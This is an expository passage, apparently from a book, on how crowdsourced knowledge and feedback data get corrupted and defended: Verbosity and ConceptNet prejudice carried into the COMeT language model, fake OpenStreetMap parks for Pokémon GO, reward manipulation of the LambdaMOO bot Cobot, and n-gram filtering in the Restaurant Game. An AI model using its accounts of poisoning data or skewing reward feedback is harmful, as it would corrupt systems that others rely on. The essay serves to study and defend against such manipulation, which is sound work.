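A game could give people another reason to supply obvious facts. Luis von Ahn's group released Verbosity in 2006, and *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (2016) describes its rules. The server pairs two players at random. The narrator sees a secret word, such as "laptop", and gives clues by completing sentence templates, for example "it has a keyboard", without using the word. The other player types guesses, and both win points when he finds the word. They take turns narrating, and a game lasts six minutes.

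The designers expected narrators to give true facts because true facts help the guesser, but a false clue can also lead to a correct guess. Suppose the secret word is "goat" and the narrator completes the template "it looks like ___" with "coat". A quick partner will see that she means the spelling. Both players get their points, and the database stores the false statement that goats look like coats.

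Robyn Speer, Catherine Havasi and Harshit Surana, who examined the game's data in 2010, found that players broke the rules this way, giving clues to a word's sound or spelling instead of its meaning. Like the player who enters both "bat" and "batt" in the animal game, they wanted points and weren't trying to corrupt anything, and a rhyme was quicker to give than a fact. Pairing players at random doesn't prevent this, since two strangers will both understand a rhyme.

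A per-example filter can catch many such clues by comparing their spelling and pronunciation with those of the secret word, and by looking for words such as "rhymes" or "letters". It will sometimes flag reasonable clues. For example, it might reject "A bat is about the same size as a rat" because "bat" and "rat" differ by only one letter. Still, catching these clues is easier than detecting lies, since the filter doesn't need facts about the things the clues describe.

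In August 2009 the ConceptNet team imported nearly 200,000 statements from the game. The blog post calls the data "rather noisy in places" and rates the statements that survived filtering about as reliable as other Open Mind statements with a score of 1, meaning those that nobody except the contributor has supported. But the import added kinds of facts that contributors to the website had never been asked for, including comparisons of size and statements of what a thing is not.

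### Asking contributors to check one another

Open Mind made voting optional, and most entries probably never received a vote. Another project, Timothy Chklovski's Learner from 2003, asked contributors to verify each other's statements as part of their work. Mindpixel, which Chris McKinstry ran from 2000 to 2005, required participants to judge 20 statements from other people as true or false before submitting one of their own. Another 20 people would then judge the new statement.

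Mindpixel also filtered users. It lowered the status of participants who consistently disagreed with the majority, or whose own statements failed to get agreement, and eventually excluded them. This would have worked well against random clicking. Someone who tosses a coin for each of 20 statements has about a 2% chance of matching the majority on 15 or more, whereas an attentive person should do so nearly every time.

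The filter has two drawbacks. First, it takes a lot of labour. Judging each of Open Mind's 700,000 sentences 20 times would have required 14 million judgments, or 1,000 from each of its 14,000 contributors. Second, the filter measures conformity. If most participants believe that a goldfish forgets everything after three seconds, the few who know better lose standing when they say so. One such disagreement would hardly matter, but a participant who knows a lot about subjects on which the public is often wrong would look rather like a vandal.

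Players of the guessing game 20Q write almost no statements of their own, so a prankster can lie about whether an axolotl has fur but has much less opportunity to add his own sentences to the database. The ConceptNet team also built a twenty-questions game, which chose the questions whose answers would most help it infer other facts about a new concept. Neither game can learn the answer to a question that nobody has written, so both still need some source of free text.

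### Why a prejudice survives agreement

A prank and a prejudice may look the same in the database. The prankster who types "a lawyer is a kind of shark" doesn't believe it, but someone who types "lawyers are dishonest" may believe it completely and think he is helping. Because he isn't trying to sabotage the system, he will pass a known-answer test about cats and bicycles.

An agreement rule filters statements by how many people type the same thing. Suppose 1,000 people complete the sentence "A lawyer is ___". Fifty of them are pranksters, and each picks one of 500 possible jokes at random. Another 50 sincerely write "dishonest". On average, only two or three pairs of pranksters will pick the same joke, and there is less than a one-in-ten chance that any three will. A rule that requires three supporters therefore removes nearly all the jokes but accepts the prejudice, which has 50 supporters.

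Under ConceptNet's scoring, the prejudice would also be harder to vote out. One opponent can bring a joke from 1 to zero, but "dishonest" would start at 50 and need 50 more votes against it than for it to reach zero. Counting repetitions measures only how many people make a statement. It gives the other 900 contributors, who wrote that a lawyer is an advocate or works in a court, no way to disagree. In this respect voting is the better check if people see the statement and most of them reject it, but it will strengthen a prejudice that the majority shares.

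The arithmetic depends on pranksters making different jokes. Different people will enter the same well-known joke, just as they will enter the same prejudice, and jokes about lawyers are probably common enough to make the two hard to tell apart.

The Brazilian project required contributors to register and log in because common sense varies from one group of people to another, as *Improving Human-Computer Interaction by Developing Culture-sensitive Applications based on Common Sense Knowledge* (2010) explains. The purpose was to build software suited to different cultures, but the contributor records could also help with prejudice. They could show that a supposedly universal fact came almost entirely from one group, which a bare count of supporters conceals, although somebody would still have to decide what to do about it.

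### Harmful statements in ConceptNet

In *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) found such statements in ConceptNet. Entries linked "lawyer" to "dishonest", gave brainwashing as a use for a church and gave sex, in cruder language, as a use for a lady. The entry about a lady looks like a prank and the one about lawyers looks like prejudice, but we can't tell from the entries what their contributors meant. Some may not come from Open Mind at all, since ConceptNet had by then added material from other sources, including dictionaries written by experts.

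The researchers collected more than 100,000 ConceptNet entries containing any of 329 words for nationalities, genders, religions and professions. They turned each entry into a sentence, hid the word for the group, and ran two classifiers on the rest. One measured sentiment (whether the language was positive or negative), and the other measured "regard" (how favourably the sentence presented the group). The sentiment classifier marked 4.5% of the sentences as non-neutral, and the regard classifier marked 3.4%.

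These percentages include favourable generalisations, such as "British people are brilliant", which Mehrabi and colleagues also count as harmful, so the share of hostile statements is smaller. The percentages are also averages, and the groups differ widely. For the worst-affected word, 17% of the entries showed negative regard. In GenericsKB, a collection of general statements taken from web pages, both classifiers marked well over a third of the sentences as non-neutral, so Open Mind's volunteers, despite their pranks and prejudices, were not obviously a worse source than the open web.

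The classifiers were fairly crude. Of the ConceptNet statements that the regard classifier marked as prejudiced, paid workers labelled only about a third that way. The sentiment classifier was right about half the time but missed roughly three-quarters of the statements the workers considered prejudiced. The workers often disagreed among themselves too, scoring 0.38 for ConceptNet on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most people can see that "asdfghjkl" is not a purpose of garages, but they differ over which generalisations are unfair, so a prejudice filter can't be built to an equally clear standard.

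### What later models inherited

Many researchers used ConceptNet as a source of common sense. In *Commonsense Knowledge Base Completion*, Li, Taheri and colleagues trained neural networks to score possible new entries, so that software could extend the collection. Others used ConceptNet to answer questions, generate dialogue and build numerical representations of words. According to Mehrabi and colleagues, earlier research had found that the word representations built with ConceptNet carried less bias than comparable ones.

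The clearest case is COMeT, a language model further trained on ConceptNet entries to produce new ones. Given a word and a relation, it completes the entry. Mehrabi and colleagues generated ten completions for every combination of their words and its 34 relations. The results included "Muslim causes terrorism" and "Mexican causes poverty", and about a quarter of the statements for the religious words showed negative regard. They also tested a story-writing model trained on ConceptNet and another collection, and up to 60% of its output about some religious groups was negative.

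This alone doesn't show that ConceptNet was the cause. Both systems began as general language models already trained on large amounts of text by people with their own prejudices. For COMeT, the researchers changed only the data, removing every ConceptNet entry that either classifier had marked as positive or negative and retraining the model on the neutral entries.

| Human ratings of COMeT's statements | Full ConceptNet | Filtered ConceptNet |
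|---|---|---|
| Neutral towards the group | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Quality score (validity) | 55.8 | 49.9 |

Removing the entries reduced the non-neutral output, but most of it remained. What remained may have come from the model's earlier training or from entries that the classifiers missed. The automatic measures changed even less. The neutral share rose from 78.2% to 78.6% by regard and from 62.6% to 63.2% by sentiment.

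The filter reduced quality more than it improved neutrality. One likely reason is that many ordinary facts are positive or negative, for example that firefighters save lives or that thieves steal, and the filter could not distinguish these from prejudice. Voting against a single bad entry avoids this loss. But the vote has to come early, because a correction on the Open Mind website could not affect a model already trained on an older copy of ConceptNet.

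## OpenStreetMap and Pokémon GO: false map entries made for advantage in a game

OpenStreetMap is a map of the world that anyone can edit. Companies copy its data into their own products, and one of them was Niantic, the developer of Pokémon GO, a phone game in which people walk around real places to catch virtual creatures. Players who wanted more creatures near home drew parks and lakes that did not exist. When volunteers found a false entry, it had usually been on the map for less than a day. Niantic copied the map at intervals of months or years, and although an old copy misses later corrections, in this case it also kept errors out.

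### Parks, nests and footpaths

When Pokémon GO appeared in July 2016, players saw a Google map, but the game also used OpenStreetMap data behind the scenes to decide where creatures would appear. *Pokemon GO Mappers* (WoodWoseWulf, 2019) explains the rules as players had pieced them together. A park could become a "nest", where about a quarter of the creatures belonged to one species. More creatures appeared near footpaths, while schools, railways and military land kept them away. In late 2017 Niantic also replaced the on-screen Google map with one drawn from OpenStreetMap.

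A player could draw a park over his own house without anyone's agreement, and the park went straight into the public map. Like the ESP Game players who typed nonsense words for points, he wanted something from the game and had no particular wish to spoil the data. The false park helped him only if Niantic copied it from OpenStreetMap into the game.

WoodWoseWulf, who both plays the game and edits the map, also met people with other motives. Some were pranksters who drew words or pictures that would show up in the game. Others were saboteurs who deleted nests or added areas that block creatures, often out of spite towards rival players. A participant in the forum thread *Beware of fake beaches (Pokémon Go)* recalled someone who drew false schools to block creatures. This person was especially hard to deal with because they also eagerly removed other players' false parks, as an honest volunteer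 would.

### What volunteers reverted, and how fast

OpenStreetMap keeps earlier versions of every feature, so an experienced volunteer can undo, or revert, an edit. In *Cartographic Vandalism in the Era of Location-Based Games* (2020), Juhász, Novack and colleagues used these repairs to find vandalism. Contributors save their edits in batches called changesets, usually with a short comment. The researchers searched the comments for words such as "revert" or "fix" together with "pokemon". Many of the matching comments gave the number of the bad changeset. Where they didn't, the researchers looked up who had last changed the repaired features.

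Researchers found 2,058 changesets with false edits from June 2016 to December 2019, affecting 10,543 map features. Parks made up 27% of the features that players created, footpaths 15% and bodies of water 5%. Players also relabelled existing features, such as by changing a building to a park.

The false edits came from 815 accounts, whose median age at the time of the edit was 46 minutes. Nearly all the players edited within a few kilometres of one spot, and most did not make false edits again in a later month. Only 174 accounts, with a median age of almost five years, repaired the map. Just under half of these worked far from home with no clear local focus, and they repaired nearly three-quarters of the false changesets.

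Volunteers repaired 11.6% of the false changesets within an hour and 65.1% within a day, while 16.5% lasted more than a week. This is good evidence that reversion works on the edits people notice, but weaker evidence about false edits in general, because the sample excludes false parks that nobody has questioned. The true total is almost certainly higher than 2,058, although a few of the reverted edits may have been honest.

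Juhász and colleagues also report that repairs became faster over the years, and suggest better detection tools as a reason. Part of the trend may come from how they collected the data. They copied the records on 30 December 2019, so a false park added that month could enter the sample only if somebody had fixed it within days, while one from 2016 could enter even if it had stood for three years. They also found that volunteers reacted faster in months with many false edits. This is harder to explain by how the data were collected, and suggests that people were watching more closely in those months.

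### Finding the false park among the real ones

Because so many offenders use accounts less than an hour old, new accounts are an obvious place to look. During a wave of false parks in April 2018, *New wave of Pokémon Go mappers* (Reichert, 2018) advised volunteers to check a list of the newest contributors in their country and to search for recently changed parks and grassland.

But honest newcomers look much the same as players who add false entries. Juhász and colleagues cite a survey in which players who mapped constructively were also especially likely to add parks and water. Neither a per-user filter for new accounts nor a per-example filter for new parks can therefore reliably separate false entries from real ones. Someone has to compare the park with an aerial photograph or know the place. Early on, some players complained that volunteers had reverted valid work, and Barth (2016),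 in *Beware Pokemon users*, conceded that this had perhaps happened in isolated cases.

Most reviewers use OSMCha, a web tool that Wille Marcel wrote in 2015 to flag suspicious changesets for people to inspect. It has rules for new contributors, parks added by new users, and certain words in the comments, including "pokemon". In December 2016, OpenStreetMap (2016) had asked players to put that word in their comments so that other volunteers could check their work. The players who do so are probably the more honest ones, and a cheat can leave the word out.

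WoodWoseWulf found or helped with 357 cases of invalid parks in 2019, across the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, using OSMCha and his own searches. So OSMCha's flags help an experienced volunteer find false edits, but nobody knows how many WoodWoseWulf missed or would have found without them.

### Asking players to stop

The volunteers also tried to persuade players. OpenStreetMap published advice for them, and *Recommendations for new (Pokémon GO) mappers by community members* (Spanholz, 2018) invited them to add the buildings and footpaths missing from their game. Reviewers commented on doubtful edits, in a friendly tone when they could.

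Neis reports in *Detecting vandalism in OpenStreetMap* (2017) that he commented on 283 changesets early that year, 45% of them connected with vandalism, and that only 20 of the contributors replied. Several thanked him or said they hadn't known that their edits went into the live map. A comment can help such people. It is hard to tell why the rest didn't reply, since most players who made false edits never returned, whether or not anybody had written to them.

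A stronger measure is a block that lasts zero hours. The player has to log in and see the message before editing again. In one such message, Snijder, of OpenStreetMap's Data Working Group, thanks Pokémon players for the real footpaths and parks they have added and warns the recipient to map only things that exist. There are no figures on how many recipients changed their habits.

Outreach has had some successes. WoodWoseWulf started by mapping a cemetery, which he hoped would attract ghost-type creatures, and later removed vandalism and guided new mappers almost daily.

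### Why occasional copies are hard to cheat

Niantic's slow updates gave the volunteers time to work. The company used copies of different ages for different parts of the game, and WoodWoseWulf reconstructed their approximate dates:

| Change in the game | Part of the game | Age of the map data |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Creatures along footpaths | From about July 2016 |
| January 2017 | Nests | From around the turn of the year |
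| November 2017 | Map on the screen | From August 2017 |
| April 2018 | Nests | From the same month |
| March 2019 | Nests and footpaths | From late February 2019 |
| July 2021 | Map on the screen | From January 2021 |

More than 300 days passed between the nest data from April 2018 and the nest data from February 2019. If players added false parks at random times in between, a park that lasted one day had less than a 1 in 300 chance of being on the map when Niantic copied it. A park that lasted a month had about a 1 in 10 chance. Both would have reached the game if it had used live map data.

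This protection depends on someone reverting the false edits. If nobody had removed the false parks, all of them would have reached the game with its next copy of the map.

A copy does not become safer just by getting older. Overture Maps (2025), which also distributes OpenStreetMap data, published a release in October 2025 with copies that were 11 to 23 days old. A park drawn an hour before such a copy was made would still be in the release unless somebody had checked for later reversions. A company could accept a new feature only after it had stood unchallenged for a week. That would have excluded 83.5% of the false changesets that Juhász and colleagues studied, but it would also have delayed honest edits by a week.

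Players' false edits clustered around Niantic's map updates, peaking in early 2017 and again between late 2017 and mid-2018. Juhász and colleagues infer that game companies could reduce vandalism by updating their maps continuously. That might well flatten the peaks, but it would also reward players sooner for each false park and quickly show them which features worked. At least some players seem to have been reacting to a past update. The wave of false parks that Reichert reported came just after Niantic had refreshed its nest data, so those parks would have had to survive until the following February to be of any use.

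The researchers also want Niantic to announce its updates and say which map features it uses, so that volunteers can prepare. But a cheat could use the same announcement to add a fake park the night before an update.

It is less certain whether the delay also discouraged players from trying. By July 2021 WoodWoseWulf was going weeks without finding a bad edit, using the same methods that had found 357 cases in 2019. He credits the long gaps between updates, better detection tools and Wayfarer, a Niantic website where players can propose real places as points of interest for the game. He thinks Wayfarer gave another outlet to players who wanted more from their neighbourhood. Tim Couwelier, another mapper who plays the game, replied that Wayfarer had probably made little difference. Because several things changed in the same period, it isn't possible to tell from the decline which of them mattered.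 The decline does fit the players' incentives, since they gained nothing from the false park itself and so had little reason to keep drawing parks that the game ignored.

Delay would be much less effective against someone who wants to deface the public map, because he gets what he wants as soon as he saves the edit. Delay may even help him if a company copies the map before the edit is removed. Juhász and colleagues mention an antisemitic edit that appeared in August 2018 on Snapchat's map, which was also based on OpenStreetMap.

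Because Niantic rarely updates its copy of the map, mistakes also stay in the game after mappers fix them. Somebody had mapped Southeastern Louisiana University a second time and labelled the duplicate a school, which kept Pokémon from appearing on campus. WoodWoseWulf deleted the duplicate in 2019, shortly after Niantic had taken its copy. In August 2022, a new student's parent asked why there was nothing to catch there.

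### The fake beaches of 2024

In April 2024 Niantic announced Wiglett, a creature that appears only on beaches. Within days, ivanbranco (2024) reported in *Beware of fake beaches (Pokémon Go)* that two people in Italy were adding nonexistent beaches to the map, and warned other volunteers to check their areas. Some of the accounts had added many parks years earlier, then stopped editing until they returned to add beaches, so a filter for new accounts would have missed them. One suspected account dated from 2019 and had made 419 changesets. All the ones the reviewer checked had the same bland comment about roads and parks.

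A participant in the thread listed the 15 accounts that had created the most beaches in a week. Three accounts with very similar names had created 435 of the 657 beaches on the list, and others suspected that they belonged to one person. One of these accounts had appeared a couple of hours after volunteers began discussing another. The Data Working Group blocked all three, and volunteers reverted the edits that looked false. Blocking does little to stop someone who can open another account the same afternoon, but reverting the beaches removes whatever he hoped to gain.

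One volunteer who spent an evening repairing the map noticed that many newcomers were adding real beaches and only needed help drawing them properly.

404 Media's *Pokémon Go Players Invent Fake Beaches on Real Maps to Catch Rare* reports that video game sites soon noticed in-game beaches on golf courses and sports fields. These sightings don't prove that any of the false edits worked, because Niantic's software might, for instance, have treated a sand bunker as a beach.

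### Detection in 2025 and 2026

OSMCha remains central to detection, and its rules now depend more on who is editing. In *Spatiotemporal Analysis of OpenStreetMap Editing Activities in Japan Using the OSMCha*, Seto (2026) examined all 740,038 changesets that contributors made in Japan from 2022 to 2025. Flags for users with several past blocks rose from 541 in 2022 to 3,710 in 2025, and flags for suspicious words rose from 387 to 4,069. The word list also includes "import" and "google", so the latter figures are not a count of Pokémon players. Two common flags for implausible changes to features disappeared over the same period.

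The share of changesets with any flag fell from 40.7% to 28.8%, but Seto attributes this mainly to the new rules, not to better editing. The lower figure still means about 68,000 flagged changesets in Japan in 2025. Juhász and colleagues cite an estimate by the mapping company Mapbox that 0.2% of OpenStreetMap edits are vandalism. If that rate held for Japanese changesets, fewer than one in 140 of the flagged ones would be vandalism, even if OSMCha flagged every case. The flags reduce the number of changesets to review, but people still have to decide which ones are vandalism.

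There are few such people. A participant in *Cyber attacks in the OSM space*, another forum thread, describes the main defence against persistent vandals as a small group of expert mappers who rely on a third-party detection service and obscure tools for reverting edits. The funding of OSMCha has been uncertain too. Mapbox hosted it for almost ten years, until the nonprofit OpenStreetMap US took over in 2024. In July 2025 the nonprofit warned that financial support for such projects was ending, but in January 2026 it made OSMCha one of its own programmes and began funding it from its main budget.

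Pokémon GO still seems to lag well behind OpenStreetMap. In March 2026, a player asked in *Regarding the OSM Sync Cut-off Date for the New Season (March 2026)* (2026) why edits from July 2025 had not yet reached the game. The player said the edits were correct and had been on OpenStreetMap for more than eight months.

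## Cobot: a chat-world agent that any user could reward or punish

Cobot, a program that joined the online community LambdaMOO in September 1999, learned from its users mainly when they rewarded or punished what it had just done. It kept what it learned from each user separate, whereas a false park on OpenStreetMap stayed on a map that everybody shared until a volunteer removed it.

Pavel Curtis founded LambdaMOO, a virtual mansion made of text, at the research centre Xerox PARC in 1990. Users type commands to move between rooms, talk, or perform actions such as hugging someone, and everyone in the same room sees the result as text. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually with five to twenty users. It was already popular there for its statistics on who interacted with whom, and for answering remarks with lines from the Unabomber's manifesto and *Planet of the Apes*. In May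 2000 its designers, a group centred on AT&T Labs, let it start conversations too.

### Nine things to do in the Living Room

Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006), in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, describe the nine actions from which Cobot chose every few minutes. In four of them, it raised a topic, either by announcing that it wanted to discuss sports or politics or by quoting a sentence from the sports or politics section of the Boston Globe. Two more started a "roll call", a local word game in which somebody types, for example, "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL" and everyone who agrees joins in. Cobot made its roll calls from a noun or a verb phrase in the recent conversation. It could also comment on the mood of the room, introduce two users it had never seen interact, or stay silent.

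Feedback only changed how often Cobot chose each of these actions, so rewards could not teach it a new insult. Roll calls left a small loophole, since a prankster could presumably say something crude and hope that Cobot would repeat it, though Cobot would not have learned the phrase.

### Rewards, punishments and hugs

Any user could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Cobot also counted some of LambdaMOO's ordinary gestures as weaker signals, so a hug was a mild reward and a spank a mild punishment.

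Cobot used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and learns to favour those that bring reward. For each user, it stored a separate set of numerical weights that linked each action to features of the situation, such as how busy the room was and whether somebody had recently started a roll call. One feature was always switched on when the user was there, and its weights recorded which actions that user liked regardless of the situation.

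All the weights began at zero, which made the nine actions equally likely. Suppose a user, Ann, rewards Cobot for starting a roll call. The learning rule raises her weights for roll calls, so Cobot becomes more likely to start one when she is present in similar circumstances. A punishment lowers those weights. Earlier actions also get some of the credit or blame.

Cobot attributed all feedback to whichever of its nine actions it had taken most recently, which was sometimes a mistake. If it quoted the Boston Globe and then answered a question from Ann, who hugged it for the answer, the hug counted as a reward for quoting the newspaper. Isbell and colleagues treat such errors as noise.

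Some of the errors may have been less random than that. Cobot kept a list of its "playmates", the users who interacted with it most, and users were already competing for places on it before the reward system existed. One told the room that she had "worked SO hard" to overtake HFh, Isbell's character. If the competition continued, anyone who hugged Cobot to climb the list was also rewarding whatever it had last done.

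### The user who liked roll calls

Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, about one every three and a half minutes. Users rewarded or punished only 3,171 of them, or 5%. Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 responded to 20 actions or fewer and 15 responded to 50 or more. One person, whom the researchers call User M, responded to 594, about 19% of the actions that received feedback.

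Most users gave too little feedback for Cobot to detect a preference, so it kept choosing almost evenly among its nine actions for them. For User M, it learned to choose roll calls with probability 0.99. User S, who responded to 69 actions, preferred comments on the mood of the room, and Cobot learned to choose these for S with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 under an even choice.

These policies affected what other people saw. When User M was in the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted strongly towards roll calls, and when M left, it returned to a more even mix. M may have loved the game or found it funny to make a program repeat itself in front of an audience, and the rewards would look the same in either case.

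User O, by contrast, seemed to dislike roll calls when there had already been several. If M and O were in the Living Room together, Cobot had to combine their wishes.

### Why Cobot learned about each user separately

The designers trained a separate value function for each user, rather than a single one on everybody's feedback, and mixed the resulting policies according to who was present. A value function estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring.

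The designers had three reasons for not using a single function for all users. Users had different tastes, and a single function would have had to learn from scratch that it mattered who was in the room. There was also too little feedback to learn this, because including which of some 250 users were present in the description of each situation would have produced an enormous number of combinations. Finally, the designers expected a few people to do an inordinate amount of training and did not want them to control Cobot's behaviour for everyone.

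The Cobot paper refers readers to Shelton's *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* for the method of combining policies. Shelton, who also worked on Cobot, imagines a household whose television chooses programmes automatically while each resident gives it feedback with a dial. A resident who turns the dial twice as far should not get twice the control, so the method gives everyone present an equal total vote, whatever the size of their rewards.

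If *k* users are present and each has the same weight, the probability of action *a* is the average of their individual policies:

P(*a*) = (P₁(*a*) + P₂(*a*) + … + P*ₖ*(*a*)) / *k*

Suppose M is in the room with nine people who have no preference. Each of their policies gives the two kinds of roll call a combined probability of 2/9, so the average is (0.99 + 9 × 2/9)/10, or about 30%. It would be 22% without M, and 38% if M were with four such people instead of nine. M's actual influence may have been larger, since the researchers describe the shift when M was present as strong, and Cobot may not have weighted everyone equally.

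A simple average also gives people a reason to exaggerate. In Shelton's example, one user wants only the first of two actions and another wants an even mix. The second user can get the even mix by rewarding only the second action, which balances the first user's vote. But when the first user leaves, the system has wrongly learned that the remaining user wants only the second action.

Shelton's algorithm instead estimates what each user wants, then finds a Nash equilibrium, a set of votes in which no user could do better by changing only their own, so users should have nothing to gain from false rewards. In simulations, the algorithm also adjusted correctly, without further training, when one source of reward disappeared. But Shelton did not test it on people who were trying to cheat, and Isbell and colleagues describe Cobot's learning rule as a variant of a different algorithm. It is therefore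 unclear how much of this protection Cobot had.

### What one function for everybody would have allowed

Nobody ran Cobot with a pooled function, so its likely effect has to be inferred. Suppose the function had added one point to an action's score for each reward and subtracted one for each punishment. Suppose also that users other than M had spread their roughly 2,600 responses evenly across the actions, about 290 per action, and were as likely to reward as to punish. Their responses would nearly cancel out, usually leaving each action within 35 points of zero. If only half of M's 594 responses were rewards for one kind of roll call, that action would score about 300.

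Cobot would then have started roll calls for the whole Living Room at all hours, even when M was logged out. Each extra roll call would also have given M another chance to reward Cobot for it. The real effect would probably have been weaker, because people like User O would have punished the repetition. But M would have needed only to be more persistent and consistent than the others, not to outnumber them.

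Users could also reward the same action repeatedly, and Cobot added the rewards together. If it had pooled everyone's feedback into one sum, a user who typed "reward" ten times would have had ten times the influence of one who typed it once. M seems to have done little of this, averaging barely one point of feedback per action, while S averaged about 1.5.

User P followed Cobot to its home room, where it was generally alone and acted more often than usual, and trained it there. If Cobot had used one pooled function for all users, P's preferences could have affected how it behaved in the Living Room before anyone there had a chance to object. Cobot recorded which room it was in, though, which might have limited the effect.

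Learning separately from each user protected people who were not in the room with M, but anyone in the room still had to read the roll calls. It also meant that Cobot could not use one person's feedback to learn what another might like. A user who had responded to 18 actions had given an average of only two responses for each of the nine kinds of action, from which Cobot learned almost nothing. Giving each pupil a separate copy of the animal game had the same drawback.

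The defence also treated each character as a separate person. With equal votes, someone who logged in as five characters in a room of ten would have had half the say, as would five friends who agreed to reward the same thing. The Cobot papers describe dominant, inconsistent and annoying users but no organised attack, so there is no evidence of how well separate learning would have withstood one.

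### Silencing Cobot and ignoring players

Most of the other controls were meant to limit Cobot's chatter. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) reports that before the launch, the designers and a few friendly users tested the learning software in a private room and adjusted how often it spoke. They knew that LambdaMOO users had little patience with talkative programs. The limit of one action every few minutes also slowed training, because a user who wanted to reward a hundred roll calls had to wait for Cobot to make them.

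*Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2000) describes two stronger controls that were in place before Cobot learned from rewards. One was a "silence" command, which any user could give to stop Cobot from speaking aloud to anyone for a random length of time, though it could still whisper to individuals. The command was useful when Cobot became irritating, but a prankster could presumably use it to spoil other people's conversations with Cobot.

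The silence command did not stop users from making Cobot fill the room with text by repeatedly asking it questions aloud. The designers therefore let themselves and a group of trusted regulars tell Cobot to ignore a player. Cobot then stopped interacting with that player, except to remind them occasionally that it was ignoring them.

This was a per-user filter run by people who knew the room. Regulars could distinguish a newcomer trying out the questions from someone being a nuisance, which they could not have done from a simple count of questions. But the filter depended on their judgement, and it would have been harder to apply to M, who was following the rules and had merely trained Cobot more than anyone else.

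### Why rewards fell while Cobot was learning

Researchers usually judge reinforcement learning by whether the average reward rises. Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, and so did the total feedback per action, counting both rewards and punishments.

Isbell and colleagues give two explanations. LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, so an action that amused them in May could bore them by August. Satisfied users also stopped bothering to respond. Users M and S both gave less feedback over time, even though Cobot increasingly did what they had rewarded.

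Here is a hypothetical example of how this can happen. At first, 22% of Cobot's actions in M's presence are roll calls, and M rewards one in five of them. Later, 60% are roll calls, but M rewards only one in twenty. Cobot now does what M wants almost three times as often, yet its average reward from M has fallen from 0.044 to 0.03 per action.

The researchers therefore compared the actions each user had rewarded with the policy Cobot had learned and with what it did when that user was present. For M and S, the three rankings agreed closely. This is good evidence that Cobot learned what these two users rewarded, but not that they still enjoyed the result. Boredom may explain part of the decline even for them.

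An increase in feedback can also be misleading. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a later experiment in which researchers deliberately made an agent behave worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed. The trainers responded with more feedback, but the agent performed worse. An operator who judged a system by how much feedback it received, whether hugs or thumbs-up ratings for a language model, could therefore mistake a decline in quality for an improvement.

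## The Restaurant Game and LIGHT: learning behaviour from role-playing strangers

Cobot learned which of nine ready-made actions its users liked. In 2007 Jeff Orkin and Deb Roy of the MIT Media Lab set out to build a system that learned the actions, too, from players. Their Restaurant Game recorded pairs of strangers acting as a waitress and a customer, and they planned to build computer-controlled characters from the recordings. Quite a few players preferred to wreck the restaurant, and the automated waitress could end up copying anything players did.

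### Dinner with a stranger

The game paired people anonymously, without showing usernames. Its only instructions were for the waitress to earn money and the customer to have dinner. In *The Restaurant Game*, Orkin and Roy (2007) analysed 5,200 games that 3,355 people completed in the first four months. An average game lasted ten minutes and contained about 85 physical actions and 40 lines of typed conversation.

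Researchers had written scripts for restaurant visits by hand since the 1970s, but these scripts fail as soon as a customer does something their author did not foresee. Orkin and Roy wanted variety, so they let players do the same few things with almost any object. Players could sit on steak and eat chairs, for example, as Orkin notes in his doctoral thesis, *Collective Artificial Intelligence* (2013).

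Several customers stole the cash register. One pair filled the restaurant with pie and beer, and another player stacked cherry cheesecakes into a staircase and climbed onto the roof. Players who knew the software behind the game tried its cheat commands, including one that killed their character and brought it back. Some also tried to run their own servers, which would have prevented the researchers from collecting data from their games.

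Orkin and Roy deliberately kept players anonymous, in the hope that people would act more freely if nobody could connect a performance with them. But this also meant that a vandal's next partner knew nothing about the vandal's earlier games.

The researchers thought some of the misbehaviour was useful data. A computer-controlled waitress has to respond when a real player walks off with the cash register, and the best examples come from games in which somebody did that. So the researchers needed to recognise strange behaviour even when they wanted to keep it in the data.

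### How likely is the next action?

Their method assumed that most people behave normally in a restaurant, even a virtual one, so pranks would be rare. It used n-grams, which are sequences of *n* consecutive words or actions. An n-gram model counts these sequences to estimate how likely each word or action is to follow the ones just before it.

Suppose that in 3,000 games the customer sits down and then reads the menu. In 1,000 of these games he eats next, and in three he picks up the cash register:

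P(eats | sits, reads menu) = 1,000 / 3,000 ≈ 0.33

P(takes register | sits, reads menu) = 3 / 3,000 = 0.001

Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of a longer sequence, so each unusual step lowers it. The model also assigns a small probability to sequences it has never seen, because otherwise a single new action would reduce the likelihood of the whole game to zero.

The best version looked at four actions at a time but only two words at a time. Orkin and Roy combined the results into one score per game, with words counting for three-quarters, and classed a game as atypical if it scored 0.04 or less. (The thesis gives the three-quarters to actions, but this doesn't fit an example in the 2007 article. A customer ate normally while trying to leave without paying and to take the waitress home with him. His game scored over 0.09 for actions and under 0.03 overall, which is impossible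 if actions make up most of the score.)

The threshold removed about 35% of the games. To diagram normal behaviour, the researchers then kept only the steps from one action to the next that appeared in more than 6.5% of the remaining games. This second cut removed about 98% of the different steps players took.

### What 300 rated games showed

To test the score, ten people read the records of 300 games that the model had not learned from. They rated each game from 1 to 7 for how closely it resembled what people do in a real restaurant. They agreed well with one another on ten games that all of them rated. Leaving out the 51 games with a neutral rating of 4, the results were:

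| Games | Typical, according to the judges | Atypical, according to the judges | Atypical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rated games | 132 | 117 | 47% |
| Kept by the filter | 99 | 32 | 24% |
| Removed by the filter | 33 | 85 | 72% |

The filter cut the atypical share roughly in half, but it also removed a quarter of the typical games. That is a useful result for a method that uses no information about restaurants except what players did in one. Still, an automated waitress that copied the remaining games at random would copy an atypical one almost a quarter of the time. Orkin and Roy also seem to have picked the threshold by looking at a plot of these same ratings, so the filter might do slightly worse on new games.

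It removed at least 118 of the 300 test games, or 39%, compared with 35% of the whole collection, possibly because most games in the collection had helped train the model and so had added to the counts used to score them. A single prank raises its own score only slightly this way, but a prank repeated by hundreds of people would score much higher and could eventually pass as normal service.

### The fortieth pie and the unfamiliar word

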